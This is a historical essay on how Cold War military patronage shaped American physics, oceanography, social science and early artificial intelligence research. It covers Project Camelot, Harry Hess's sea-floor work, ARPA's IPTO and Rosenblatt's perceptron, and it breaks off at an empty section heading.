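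Two physicists who had studied with Oppenheimer at Berkeley wrote competing quantum mechanics textbooks. Leonard Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation on page 21 and provided excellent exercises. David Bohm, who had taught classes of about twenty, reached it on page 191, after a long discussion of what the theory means. Reviewers admired both books, but Schiff's became the standard and went through three editions, while Bohm's was never reissued in his lifetime. Their different approaches may not fully explain this outcome, because Princeton forced Bohm out in 1951 after he refused to name suspected communists to Congress, and he left the country.

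The number of graduate students also influenced which research a department supported. In the 1950s Berkeley let go Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on difficult points in quantum field theory, because the department had more than two hundred graduate students who needed thesis topics and his subject was "not the sort of work that can readily be used" for them. The chairman had no complaint about Good's teaching or productivity.

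A correlation among lecture courses could have other causes, since small departments may have hired more philosophical teachers. The changes that followed the collapse make Kaiser's explanation more convincing. When Stanford's incoming class fell from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972, the department included essay or short-answer questions in 40 per cent of its examination problems, nearly double the earlier proportion, and started a seminar on speculative physics. In some new textbooks of the 1970s, half of the problems required answers in words. Students in 1972 might have demanded such courses anyway, as the wider culture was changing too, but Stanford's faculty made its changes within two or three years of losing the students.

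The international comparison in Kaiser's slides bears directly on Forman's argument. Western European departments had little enrolment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept long sections on philosophy. In Britain and Canada, enrolments grew much as they did in the United States, and the textbooks were similar to American ones. So the number of students was probably the decisive factor, whoever paid for them. American security money did unintentionally change how a generation understood quantum theory, but a civilian education ministry that enrolled as many students would have had a similar unintended effect.

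### Whether evidence could refute the distortion thesis

As Forman framed it, the thesis is nearly impossible to refute, because a physicist's report of having chosen a topic freely can be counted as an illusion of autonomy. Kevles answers that physics is whatever physicists do, but by that definition no sponsor could ever distort it. Progress on the question requires specifying what would have been different without the military and where the difference should appear.

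The thesis is almost certainly false if it means that the amount of fundamental physics fell. If the total budget grew 25-fold, spending on fundamental work fell only if its share of the budget dropped to less than one twenty-fifth of its earlier value. Even if all physics before the war had been fundamental, the share would have had to fall below 4 per cent, which the AEC's accelerators alone make very unlikely. Costs also rose, so 25 times the money did not buy 25 times the results, but the margin is wide.

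A claim about the share of physics that was fundamental is more plausible, and it is compatible with Kevles's account of physics growing in every direction. But it depends on what counts as fundamental. Martin and Janssen describe how, from the 1960s, particle physicists persuaded others that the most fundamental research took place at the smallest scales. Solid-state physicists, who study crystals, semiconductors and other bulk matter, replied that a result can also be fundamental because neighbouring fields use it, or because it concerns laws that appear only when many particles act together. Solid-state physics had been the largest division of the American Physical Society since the early 1960s. Its growth was a turn away from fundamental questions by the particle physicists' definition, but not necessarily by the others. Historians have also paid less attention to solid-state physics.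 Martin and Janssen searched a database of the history of science and found 882 items on particle, nuclear and high-energy physics, but only 65 on solid-state physics and related fields.

An interest in instruments doesn't show that research had a military patron, because private money also supported their development. Physics Today's *Cold War science* recounts that the Phoenix Project, a privately funded programme at Michigan for the peaceful uses of nuclear physics, supported Donald Glaser's invention of the bubble chamber. Particle physicists used the device to make fundamental discoveries.

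A fair test would first define fundamental physics, perhaps using physicists' own categories from the 1930s. It would then compare the share of papers in each category over time in the United States and in a country where physics also grew quickly but the military paid for less of it. If the fundamental share fell no further in the United States than in the other country, the thesis would be wrong. Forman's budget figures cannot replace this count, because they show who paid for the research, not what it was about. A similar test for individuals would compare physicists before and after their first defence contract, and would have to select them without regard to their later fame. Bromberg's work on Scully suggests what such a test might find, but it rests on one main case and so cannot show how common the pattern was.

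Testing Forman's remark about lost control requires cases where physicists and their sponsors wanted different things. The few in this history give mixed evidence. The AEC overruled its scientific advisers in 1948, but to give physicists an extra accelerator. ARPA's secrecy shut Gould out of his own project, while the Air Force let Townes switch from infrared to visible light. Open disagreements are also rare in the files because physicists knew roughly what each agency liked, and few would have spent weeks on a proposal they expected it to refuse. This supports Forman's view, but any topics physicists gave up this way would be missing from the agencies' records, and a historian would have to look for them in private letters and notebooks.

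## Ocean science and social science under military funding, 1946–1969

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, has studied which topics scientists neglect when their patron has no use for them. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), she argues that US Navy funding gave oceanographers important new knowledge but also left lasting gaps. Ocean science suits this question better than physics does because research ships are expensive and few other patrons could pay for them. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* (2022), a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, overstates the case only slightly when it calls the Office of Naval Research the field's sole American patron for several decades.

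American social scientists took military money in the same years. Their field makes a useful comparison with ocean science because most of them did not need ships, and a few large foundations were also willing to fund their work.

### Why submarines needed oceanography

Navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound, because light and most radio waves fade quickly in sea water. Sound travels faster in water that is warmer, saltier or under more pressure. At around 10°C, one extra degree adds about 3.6 metres per second. Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Below the warm surface water lies the thermocline, where the temperature drops rapidly with depth. Sound slows down there, so a ship's sonar beam bends steeply downwards and misses a region further out where a submarine can hide.

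Deeper still, the temperature hardly changes and the growing pressure speeds sound up again. Sound therefore travels slowest at one depth, and waves that move above or below that depth bend back towards it. Low-pitched noises can travel thousands of kilometres in this channel. Weir describes how Frederick Hunt of Harvard proposed in May 1950 that listening stations on shore could use this long-range sound to search an entire ocean for submarines. A summer study by scientists and naval officers that year led to the network the Navy later built. To use it well, the Navy needed to know the water temperature and the shape of the sea floor almost everywhere.

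These needs led oceanographers to ask why the thermocline exists at all, a question most of them had ignored. Heat mixing down from the surface ought to blur it over time. Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons answered with a model of the deep ocean in which cold, dense water sinks near the poles, the Earth's rotation steers it into narrow currents along the western sides of the ocean basins, and it rises slowly almost everywhere else. The rising cold water balances the heat coming down. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, count this among the cases where a sponsor changed how scientists thought about their subject, and here the change seems to have been for the better.

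The Navy also paid for maps of underwater mountains, trenches and mid-ocean ridges. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, Oreskes writes that the Navy "did not care why there were ridges and escarpments". It wanted to know where they were, and scientists could work out the reasons for themselves.

### Harry Hess and the secret sea floor

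Those maps later became evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of rigid plates that move. Historians have usually given the Navy some of the credit for the theory, but Oreskes thinks the Navy delayed it by keeping the maps secret. Her main evidence comes from Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton.

In the 1930s Hess studied the Caribbean, and he and others were already connecting earthquakes and volcanoes with movements of the crust. He joined the naval reserve, and the Navy called him up in 1941. *An Evidentiary and Epistemic Shift* recounts that he commanded the USS Cape Johnson, an assault transport whose tasks included echo sounding in the Pacific. An echo sounder measures the time a pulse of sound takes to reach the bottom and return, and the depth is half that time multiplied by the speed of sound in water. *Harry Hess and the Sea's Floor* (The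 Mountain Mystery, 2015) reports that by the middle of 1945 Hess had measured trenches ten kilometres deep in what geologists had thought was a flat, muddy plain. He also found flat-topped underwater mountains, which he named guyots.

Hess published his findings on guyots, but the Navy classified much of the other wartime geophysical work and continued to classify such work in peacetime. Oceanographers could not show depth measurements to colleagues who lacked a security clearance, which only US citizens could get. Scientists called this "the Navy's Iron Curtain", according to a talk Oreskes gave at a meeting covered by Live Science in *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*. Some mapmakers got around the secrecy by "degrading" the data, publishing a version too coarse to reveal the individual soundings.

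In 1960 Hess proposed sea-floor spreading, the theory that new crust forms at the mid-ocean ridges, moves outwards and eventually sinks into the trenches. Oreskes says that this was nearly the same work he had been doing in 1938, and that he returned to it because of what British colleagues had published. She concludes that secrecy delayed the field by decades.

Hess's case makes it harder to argue that secrecy delayed the theory for so long. He had collected many of the Pacific soundings himself, so the rules did not hide those from him, yet he still took fifteen years to produce the theory. Secrecy may have deprived him of critics and collaborators who would have seen the pattern sooner. He thought it did harm and strongly criticised the Navy for it.

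Oreskes repeated her argument in a 2025 lecture in London, and John Milsom, who writes on the history of geology, replied that scientists in the 1930s lacked the key evidence. Much of that evidence was magnetic. Rock that cools at a ridge records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and because the field reverses from time to time, a spreading sea floor acquires parallel stripes. Dividing a stripe's distance from the ridge by its age gives the average speed at which it moved away. The instruments that detected these stripes did not exist before the war. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, ran the first survey to map them, and the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego paid for the magnetic measurements from his discretionary budget.

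Milsom adds that scientists became confident about the pattern of deep earthquakes only in the 1960s, when a worldwide network of seismographs began operating, largely to detect nuclear tests. The network thus provided evidence for plate tectonics while such evidence was being withheld under another security programme. Weir cites the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who found that government funding for this kind of seismology rose 30-fold and that the seismologists got the science they wanted from it.

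Milsom has a good answer to the claim of a thirty-year delay. A delay of a few years seems plausible, because after 1945 the Navy held measurements that most geologists could not see. But many geologists of the 1950s worked on land, disliked the idea of moving continents and might have ignored the full maps even if they had seen them.

### Questions that nobody paid for

Historians can trace secrecy through the classification markings on documents, but it is much harder to show that funding kept scientists from asking a question in the first place.

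Oreskes's main example is marine biology. In 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed searching for the giant squid with Alvin, a small research submarine that the Navy had paid for and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operated. He did not get his dives, and nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until a Japanese team did so in 2004. Science News suggests that this could have happened much sooner. That may be true, but civilian agencies had been paying for Alvin's dives since the 1970s, so the Navy can hardly be responsible for the last thirty years of the delay.

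The effect of underwater noise on whales and other animals is a better example, because the Navy was making much of the noise. Watkins and Ohnesorge note that neglecting marine biology also meant neglecting research that might have shown naval equipment to be harmful. The lack of research became a problem for oceanographers in the 1990s, when they proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud sounds across whole oceans. Sound takes about 3,300 seconds to travel 5,000 kilometres, and it arrives about a tenth of a second earlier if the water along the way warms by a hundredth of a degree. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise could hurt sea mammals. The oceanographers had little evidence to answer them with, and few professional ties to the biologists who might have helped.

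No patron can pay for everything, so a lack of funding does not by itself show that a patron caused ignorance about a topic. A convincing case also needs evidence that scientists wanted to study the topic at the time and had no other source of money, and preferably that they made some quick progress once another source appeared. Marine biology partly meets this standard. Even Weir, who rejects most of what historians like Oreskes say about the Navy, agrees that the subject was short of money after the war because ONR cared far more about physical oceanography. When civilian agencies began to share the cost of Alvin, its passengers soon found hot springs on the sea floor, surrounded by animals that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

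Other evidence is less favourable to Oreskes. The Scripps Institution changed its mission from biology to oceanography in 1925, according to *The History of Science in the United States*, long before the Navy was an important patron. Alvin's history is ambiguous too. Oreskes shows that the Navy wanted it for salvage and underwater acoustics, and that science followed the military missions, contrary to the popular story that curious scientists had it built to look for hot springs. But she also found that oceanographers showed little interest in using Alvin during its first three years, which suggests that the Navy was not the only obstacle to deep-sea biology.

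Weir mainly objects to Oreskes's choice of sources. In an earlier article on Alvin and the hot springs, Oreskes used the oceanographic institutions' archives but not ONR's own records, which would show why an official refused a proposal. Oreskes explains in her book that working on the military side would have required a security clearance, and that the Navy could then have censored what she wrote. Weir says most of the useful ONR files are no longer secret. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology also wants more of the Navy's point of view.

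Interviews cannot fill the gap, because scientists described their motives differently to different audiences. Oceanographers joked about "painting their projects blue", meaning inventing a naval use for work they wanted to do anyway. Oreskes thinks they more often did the reverse, later leaving out military purposes they had shared at the time. Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, wrote to NSF in 1959 that ONR's support had been generous and, in physical oceanography, unrestrictive, but that the institution's dependence on military projects had influenced the direction of its research. He had a reason to say so, since he was asking NSF for money, but as director he was also in a good position to know.

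### Social scientists and their patrons

Social scientists turned to the military partly because they could get little money from the new civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). Until 1954, federal law all but prevented NSF from funding most social research, as the historian Joy Rohde explains in an essay for the Stimson Center. The Social Science Research Council's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research* adds that many influential physical scientists feared that funding social science would provoke a backlash in Congress and hurt their own fields. The Office of Naval Research, by contrast, spent more than $17 million on psychology at over 120 universities in its first decade. The Defense Department was spending $15 million a year on the other social sciences by the early 1960s, and $40 million by 1967.

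Rohde argues that this money changed what scholars studied. Between the wars, foundations had paid scholars such as Quincy Wright at the University of Chicago to study the obstacles to world peace. By the 1960s, studies of nuclear escalation and of ways to defeat communist insurgents dominated the study of international affairs, many of them from military-funded institutes. Peace research had little money and a reputation for idealism. But the Cold War would have made scholars more interested in nuclear weapons regardless of who funded their work, and Rohde does not separate the effect of the money from that of the Cold War itself.

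Methods changed as well. In *Shaky Foundations*, Solovey (2013) compares the military, NSF and the Ford Foundation as patrons of social science in the early Cold War and finds that all three favoured work that imitated physics. According to Glander's review of the book, *Clearing the Ground for New Beginnings*, that meant narrow, mostly quantitative studies that claimed to be value-free, even when their purpose was to control people's behaviour. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, who attacked this style, had trouble funding his own research.

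Two of the three patrons were civilian, so the preference for quantitative work cannot have come only from the military. But the Ford Foundation was not fully independent, since many advisers and grantees of its behavioural science programme (1951–1957) were doing military or intelligence work at the same time. Conservative politicians also suspected social scientists of left-wing sympathies, and a neutral, technical style gave them some protection whoever funded them.

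### Project Camelot

Project Camelot, the best-known military project in social science, ended before it had properly begun. The Special Operations Research Office (SORO), an Army-funded institute run by American University in Washington, began planning it in 1964 as a study of why revolutions happen. *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints the description that SORO sent to scholars in December 1964. The planners wanted to find out whether they could build a general model to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries. They hoped to measure a country's potential for internal war and identify what a government could do to reduce it.

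Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, has written the most detailed account. The planners expected to spend between $4 million and $6 million over three or four years, which would have made Camelot the largest social science project in the country since the war. Their theory came from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who distinguished the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep social divisions, from the precipitants that set it off. The work was to go in stages:

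- a first year spent building a model from existing research
- 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940, to test which conditions mattered
- field studies of five countries that seemed close to revolution, with Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela as the likely candidates
- a final test of the model's predictions in one country

The director, Rex Hopper, was a sociologist who had first gone to Latin America as a missionary. He and many of his colleagues believed they were offering the Army an alternative to violence. The project was unclassified, and they did not hide its sponsor.

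Chile was not on Camelot's list of countries, but in the spring of 1965 the anthropologist Hugo Nutini, who was travelling there on other business, agreed to sound out local scholars for SORO. He told them that NSF was paying for the project. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Chile, had turned down an invitation from Hopper and still had the document naming the Army as sponsor, which he showed to Chilean colleagues. The United States had sent troops to the Dominican Republic that April, and both left-wing and right-wing Chilean newspapers denounced a Pentagon plot. In mid-June the American ambassador, who had known nothing of Nutini's visit, sent Washington an angry cable. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled Camelot on 8 July, hours before a congressional inquiry was to open.

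Rohde argues that a quarrel between departments ended the project, more than ethical concerns about the research. The State Department resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy. In 1965 the Defense Department had more than $20 million for social research, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000. In May the State Department had already asked the Army to drop a planned study of French-Canadian separatism, which might have offended Canada, but it made no such request on behalf of the Latin American countries. The Army agreed to drop the Canadian study on 8 June.

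### What happened to the research

Solovey argues that Camelot's collapse started an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars came to doubt that social science could be neutral. Rohde finds little sign of such a revolution in 1965 and 1966. Some critics were scathing, including Nisbet (1966), who in *Project Camelot* called Camelot the "worst conceived, worst advised, worst designed, and worst executed" of projects. But many prominent social scientists defended it, and no American professional association condemned it. They directed most of their anger at the State Department, which had won the power to review such research abroad. Even Galtung wrote that he had no general objection to Defense Department funding. Broad opposition came a few years later, with the Vietnam War, so the change Solovey describes may have happened later than he claims.

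The day after Camelot was cancelled, the Army gave SORO a new task, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency", and told the staff to divide the work into small studies with no visible connection between them. In August the Pentagon's research director ordered the services to classify documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal affairs. Lyle McAlister, a historian who worked for SORO under a subcontract, recalled that "no restrictions were placed on freedom of research" at first, and that the Army imposed them after Camelot. His account is useful because it compares the same researcher and sponsor before and after. In his case, the criticism of Camelot led to less openness, although the critics had wanted more.

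SORO changed its name in 1966, and American University gave it up in 1969 after student protests. Almost all of its staff moved to the American Institutes for Research, a private organisation. Rohde concludes in her later book *Armed with Expertise*, according to Dayé's review, that the protesters moved this kind of research out of other academics' sight without ending it. Contract organisations continued it for the government and were still doing so during the War on Terror. Congress did cut the budget, and Rohde reports in her Stimson Center essay that defence spending on social research about foreign affairs fell to $3.3 million in 1969 and to almost nothing in the following years.

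Dayé accepts that social science split in two but doubts that Rohde has shown military influence on the older, academic part. The military created institutes like SORO for its own purposes, so their work does not show what happened to existing departments. Many American social scientists without military sponsors also wanted to predict and influence social change. He says Rohde would have needed to compare social scientists with and without military sponsors to isolate the sponsor's effect.

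### Shared questions and other money

The Navy and physical oceanographers wanted the same measurements, even when their reasons differed. A submarine captain and a geologist, for example, could both use the same depth measurements. The Navy's interests diverged from the oceanographers' when the scientists wanted to publish, and the Navy shared few interests with marine biologists to begin with.

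In social science the shared interest was more superficial. The Army and the academics both wanted to know why revolutions happen, but Camelot's planners treated revolution as a problem for governments to prevent, and many Chileans disagreed. It is also unclear whether the academics arrived at the question themselves, since Eckstein had set out his theory in a 1963 report on social science and national security. The sponsor's identity could also ruin the research, which was not a risk when studying fish. People who suspect an interviewer of working for a foreign army may refuse to answer, or lie.

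Social scientists had more sources of money than oceanographers. They could apply to foundations and, after 1954, to NSF, and many could work cheaply in a library, so American University could drop its Army institute without giving up social science. Still, in fiscal year 1968 the Defense Department had $27 million for research on foreign areas, while the State Department had $5 million. ONR had been paying for most ship operations since the war, so oceanographers who did without Navy money often had to stay ashore, and Woods Hole could not have kept its ships at sea.

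## ARPA and the making of artificial intelligence as a field, 1956–1969

Oceanographers depended on the Navy because ships were expensive. In the 1960s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers similarly came to depend on the Pentagon because few universities could afford the computers they needed. But other patrons had funded them first, and by the time the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding them, they had already made some of the choices that people later attributed to its money.

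### AI before ARPA

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of group work on machine intelligence. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation's officers were sceptical and pressed him to bring in more people. He applied with the young mathematician Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. Their proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation gave them $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries, and the companies paid their own staff. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "artificial intelligence"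 began as a brand name invented to win this grant.

Industry supported some early AI research but did not become the field's main patron. Bell had supported Shannon's early work on chess-playing machines, and IBM welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories after the 1956 workshop. But IBM's interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

Two of the Dartmouth participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, already had a military patron. Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and consulted for the RAND Corporation, where he met Newell. With Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, they wrote the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work through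 RAND, including the computer.

Trying every possible proof is hopeless. If each step offers ten choices, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Newell and Simon therefore gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save time but can fail. One was to work backwards. To prove B, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A.

The Air Force's influence on this choice of problem is hard to find, since nobody there needed proofs of theorems in logic. Newell later stressed that the work followed the agenda of Simon's business school at Carnegie, which wanted formal models of how people make decisions. But the school's own money came largely from the Ford Foundation, ONR and the Air Force, so its agenda was not independent of military patrons.

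McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at MIT in the late 1950s through a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who directed the military-funded Research Laboratory of Electronics. They received "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" and in return agreed to supervise some graduate students in mathematics. There McCarthy developed LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols. A LISP program is itself a list, so one program can examine or change another. LISP also reclaimed computer memory automatically, an idea that later languages such as Java adopted.

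### Licklider's office

ARPA came to AI through command and control, the military problem of how commanders gather information about a changing situation and send out orders. The Kennedy administration wanted better systems for this, and in June 1961 the Pentagon's research director gave ARPA the task. The Institute for Defense Analyses completed a report for ARPA that November. Its staff thought people commonly overrated what computers could do for a commander, but they still recommended basic research on subjects including pattern perception, problem solving and learning. In 1962 ARPA set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to run the programme.

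IPTO's first director was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT and consulted for the laboratory that developed SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air defence network. He was especially interested in time-sharing. Most computer users then handed in their programs on punched cards and came back later for the results. A time-shared computer switches between many people at terminals so quickly that each seems to have it alone. If a typical user keeps the processor busy for 3 per cent of the time, about thirty people can share it. Licklider imagined "thinking centres" where scientists would share programs and stored knowledge in this way, and eventually a network connecting the centres.

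The 1961 report had not mentioned time-sharing, yet eight of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded were working on something related to it. The programme manager had changed the agenda within months of arriving, without a request from the services. But he had developed his ideas in contact with them. In 1957 he had sketched a network of thinking centres in a paper whose title presented the network as a wiser version of SAGE.

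Licklider also had to explain why a defence agency should pay for AI. According to the National Research Council's summary of his 1964 paper, he argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. His own wording was more guarded. He wrote that AI researchers happened to be working on problems also basic to command and control, and that their tools looked useful for processing military information. In 1960 he had argued for a partnership between people and computers, partly because he expected that machines would not be able to do much military thinking by themselves for a long time.

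ONR had supported many small projects and taken outside advice on most of them, whereas IPTO gave large sums to a few groups. Haigh writes that ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific deliverables. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, adds that the office approved projects quickly and that its managers often conceived and designed them as well as funding them. Roy Rosenzweig's *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, a review of several histories of the Internet, repeats a well-known example from 1966, when Robert Taylor, IPTO's third director, told his superior that he wanted to connect ARPA's incompatible computers, and the superior added a million dollars to his budget on the spot.

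The directors also chose their own successors, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old specialist in computer graphics, and Sutherland picked Taylor. Licklider later rejoined the MIT faculty and ran an ARPA-funded project there, then returned to direct IPTO in 1974. These arrangements would look like a conflict of interest to a modern auditor, but they also meant that the people choosing the research understood it, which Norberg considers a main reason for the office's success.

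Project MAC, which Licklider ran at MIT, had been one of IPTO's first large commitments. It was mainly a time-sharing project, but about a third of its $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. Minsky and his colleagues thus received roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. IPTO also funded Newell's group at Carnegie. After McCarthy moved to Stanford, IPTO made his new laboratory there a third centre, and in 1965 it increased Stanford's allocation enough to pay for better computers and five large team projects.

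The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation near the university, opened its own AI centre in 1966 under Charles Rosen. Its stated aim, to build automatons capable of "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", sounds military. In practice the staff built Shakey, a robot on wheels, and had to do much basic research on vision, language and planning to make it work.

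### What the money favoured

ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. A funder with such a large share can hardly avoid affecting a field's agenda, even if its officials never tell anyone what to study.

Time-sharing is the clearest case, because there Licklider sometimes told researchers what to do. In 1963 he agreed to fund Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at SRI who had proposed building an interactive workstation around a small computer of his own. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of kilometres away. Engelbart recalled that the first year was very unproductive as a result. Wesley Clark, who designed some of the best interactive computers of the period at MIT, had warned in 1960 that time-sharing had serious limitations. Early time-shared systems could not support graphics, which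 commanders would need to see a situation on a screen. IPTO's commitment to time-sharing was therefore a poor fit with its military mission in the short run, although it suited Licklider's own plans very well.

ARPA's money also went mainly to symbolic AI, in which a programmer represents facts and goals as symbols, such as "block A is on block B", and writes rules for manipulating them. The main alternative was to build networks of simple artificial neurons that learned from examples. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon had all committed themselves to the symbolic approach before IPTO existed, so ARPA did not need to impose it. By choosing these four men's laboratories, the agency gave researchers using their approach the best computers and most of the graduate students.

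The concentration then reinforced itself. AI research needed expensive machines, so a group without ARPA support could not easily catch up, while enrolments at the funded centres grew rapidly. Students learned the methods of their laboratory and took them elsewhere. The influence was still visible in 1977. Haigh reports that six of the nine invited papers at the field's main international conference that year were by Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. These researchers were also very good at AI. Four of the first ten people to win the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, were the founders of the three main laboratories. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of talent from that of funding.

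AI researchers had few possible patrons besides ARPA. Haigh notes that in the 1950s and 1960s the civilian National Science Foundation had no directorate for computer science and made few grants for computing research, although it helped universities buy computers. The National Research Council estimates that the government already supplied about three quarters of the computer field's funding in the 1950s. Without ARPA, AI would probably have remained a set of small projects like the one at MIT in the late 1950s, and those projects also depended on military money.

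### The Navy's perceptron

Critics of ARPA's choices often point to neural networks, which now dominate AI and may have lost out on funding because ARPA backed symbolic AI. The military also funded the best-known early network, the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, developed it with money from ONR.

His first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors connected mostly at random to 512 "association units", which in turn were connected to eight response units. A response unit multiplies each signal v it receives by an adjustable weight w and adds up the results. It switches on if

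w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ,

where θ is its threshold. When the machine gives a wrong answer, the training procedure raises or lowers the weights of the active connections slightly. Rosenblatt conjectured that if any set of weights could sort all the examples correctly, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. He was right, as even Minsky later acknowledged.

In July 1958, before the Mark 1 was finished, Rosenblatt and an ONR official presented the project to the press in Washington, using a simulation on the Weather Bureau's computer. The program learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Marshall Yovits, who managed the project's funding at ONR, later defended the publicity, arguing that a government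 agency needs public support. Rosenblatt complained about the coverage, which hardened opposition among symbolic AI researchers. Minsky, who had gone to high school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences for years.

In about 1963 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just come to MIT, began working out what perceptrons could not do. For example, suppose a response unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂, and switches on when the weighted sum reaches a threshold θ. If it is to switch on when exactly one input is 1, then w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Staying off when both inputs are 0 requires θ > 0, and staying off when both are 1 requires w₁ + w₂ < θ. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all of these conditions. Rosenblatt's association units could solve this small case, but Minsky and Papert proved that a larger version, deciding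 whether a picture has an odd number of lit points, requires at least one association unit connected to every point. In the Mark 1 each unit was connected to no more than 40 of the 400.

Funding for neural networks began to decline before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, although short histories usually say the book ended that funding until the 1980s. Minsky recalled that by 1965 people were worried because the machines did not seem to be getting anywhere, although their builders wanted money for bigger ones. He and Papert openly wanted to stop this funding, and Papert later admitted some hostility behind the work. Their laboratory was competing for the same money, so they had an interest in the result, but this does not make their theorems less true.

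Rosen's group at SRI illustrates the shift from neural networks to symbolic AI. It spent the early 1960s building a neural network called Minos, but did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, late in the project. Symbolic researchers at the ARPA centres had much better access to machines. After Minos ended, the group took up symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey. It is one of the few groups that can be followed from one approach to the other. The reason for the move remains uncertain, since the group might have given up on Minos even if ARPA had never offered money for robots.

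Neural network researchers also had problems that money could not easily have solved. They had no good method for training networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights, which overcome the limits described in Minsky and Papert's book. Their hardware was also clumsy, since each adjustable weight in the Mark 1 was a small motor turning a control knob, and 512 of them filled a room.

ARPA's preference for a few symbolic laboratories further weakened neural network research, which was already struggling, though "starved" is probably too strong a word. A patron that spread its money more widely would have had a better chance of keeping some of the neural network groups going. Military aims explain little of this, since ONR was as military as ARPA, and a machine that learned to recognise patterns would have been at least as useful to the services as one that proved theorems.

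### The review of machine translation

Machine translation, another early beneficiary of military money, lost its support much more abruptly. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency jointly sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the field's progress. In its 1966 report, the committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and found that the government had no shortage of human translators, though it favoured further research in computational linguistics. According to Haigh, American funding for machine translation dried up after the report.

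Machine translation researchers had been vulnerable because their sponsors wanted translations, which they could also buy from human translators. Anyone could compare the quality and price of the two. Minsky's laboratory faced no such comparison, because nobody yet supplied general machine intelligence. Researchers in both fields had made extravagant promises. In 1960 Simon had predicted that within much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organisation. But in 1966, the year of the ALPAC report, ARPA was still funding AI generously and without a comparable review.

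ALPAC also counts against the view that military patrons supported whatever suited their purposes. The armed services and intelligence agencies had an obvious use for quick translations of Russian, but they stopped funding machine translation because it did not work well enough. The civilian agency among the sponsors reached the same conclusion.

### Military ideas in the machines

In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards argues that military aims shaped the ideas of computer science, including AI, as well as its budgets. His "closed world" is a vision of global conflict as a system that a central authority could watch and manage with computers. He writes that practical military objectives "guided technological development down particular channels" (quoted in Rosenzweig). Edwards traces Licklider's interest in how people and machines communicate to his wartime research on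 noise in battlefield communications. When Licklider explained in 1960 why batch processing was inadequate, one of his examples was a commander trying to direct a battle with it.

Edwards's most vivid case is Igloo White, a computerised system on which the Air Force spent nearly $1 billion a year from 1967 to 1972, during the Vietnam War. It used hidden sensors to detect trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail and guide bombers to them. The enemy fooled the sensors with recorded truck noises and bags of urine, and the Air Force counted the resulting raids on empty jungle as successes. This is strong evidence about how the military thought, but Igloo White did not come out of Minsky's or McCarthy's laboratory, so we can learn little from it about what people there were doing.

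Rosenzweig admires the book but complains that Edwards never makes clear how computing would be different today without defence funding. This problem is quite serious for AI, because if military ideas had shaped the field's concepts, its early programs would probably differ from those that researchers wrote with other money. Yet McCarthy and his colleagues set out their central idea, that people can describe intelligence precisely enough to program it, in an application to a private foundation. Licklider does not fully fit Edwards's argument either. He was close to the Air Force, as Edwards says, but used that position to argue against handing decisions over to automatic systems.

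### How free the researchers were

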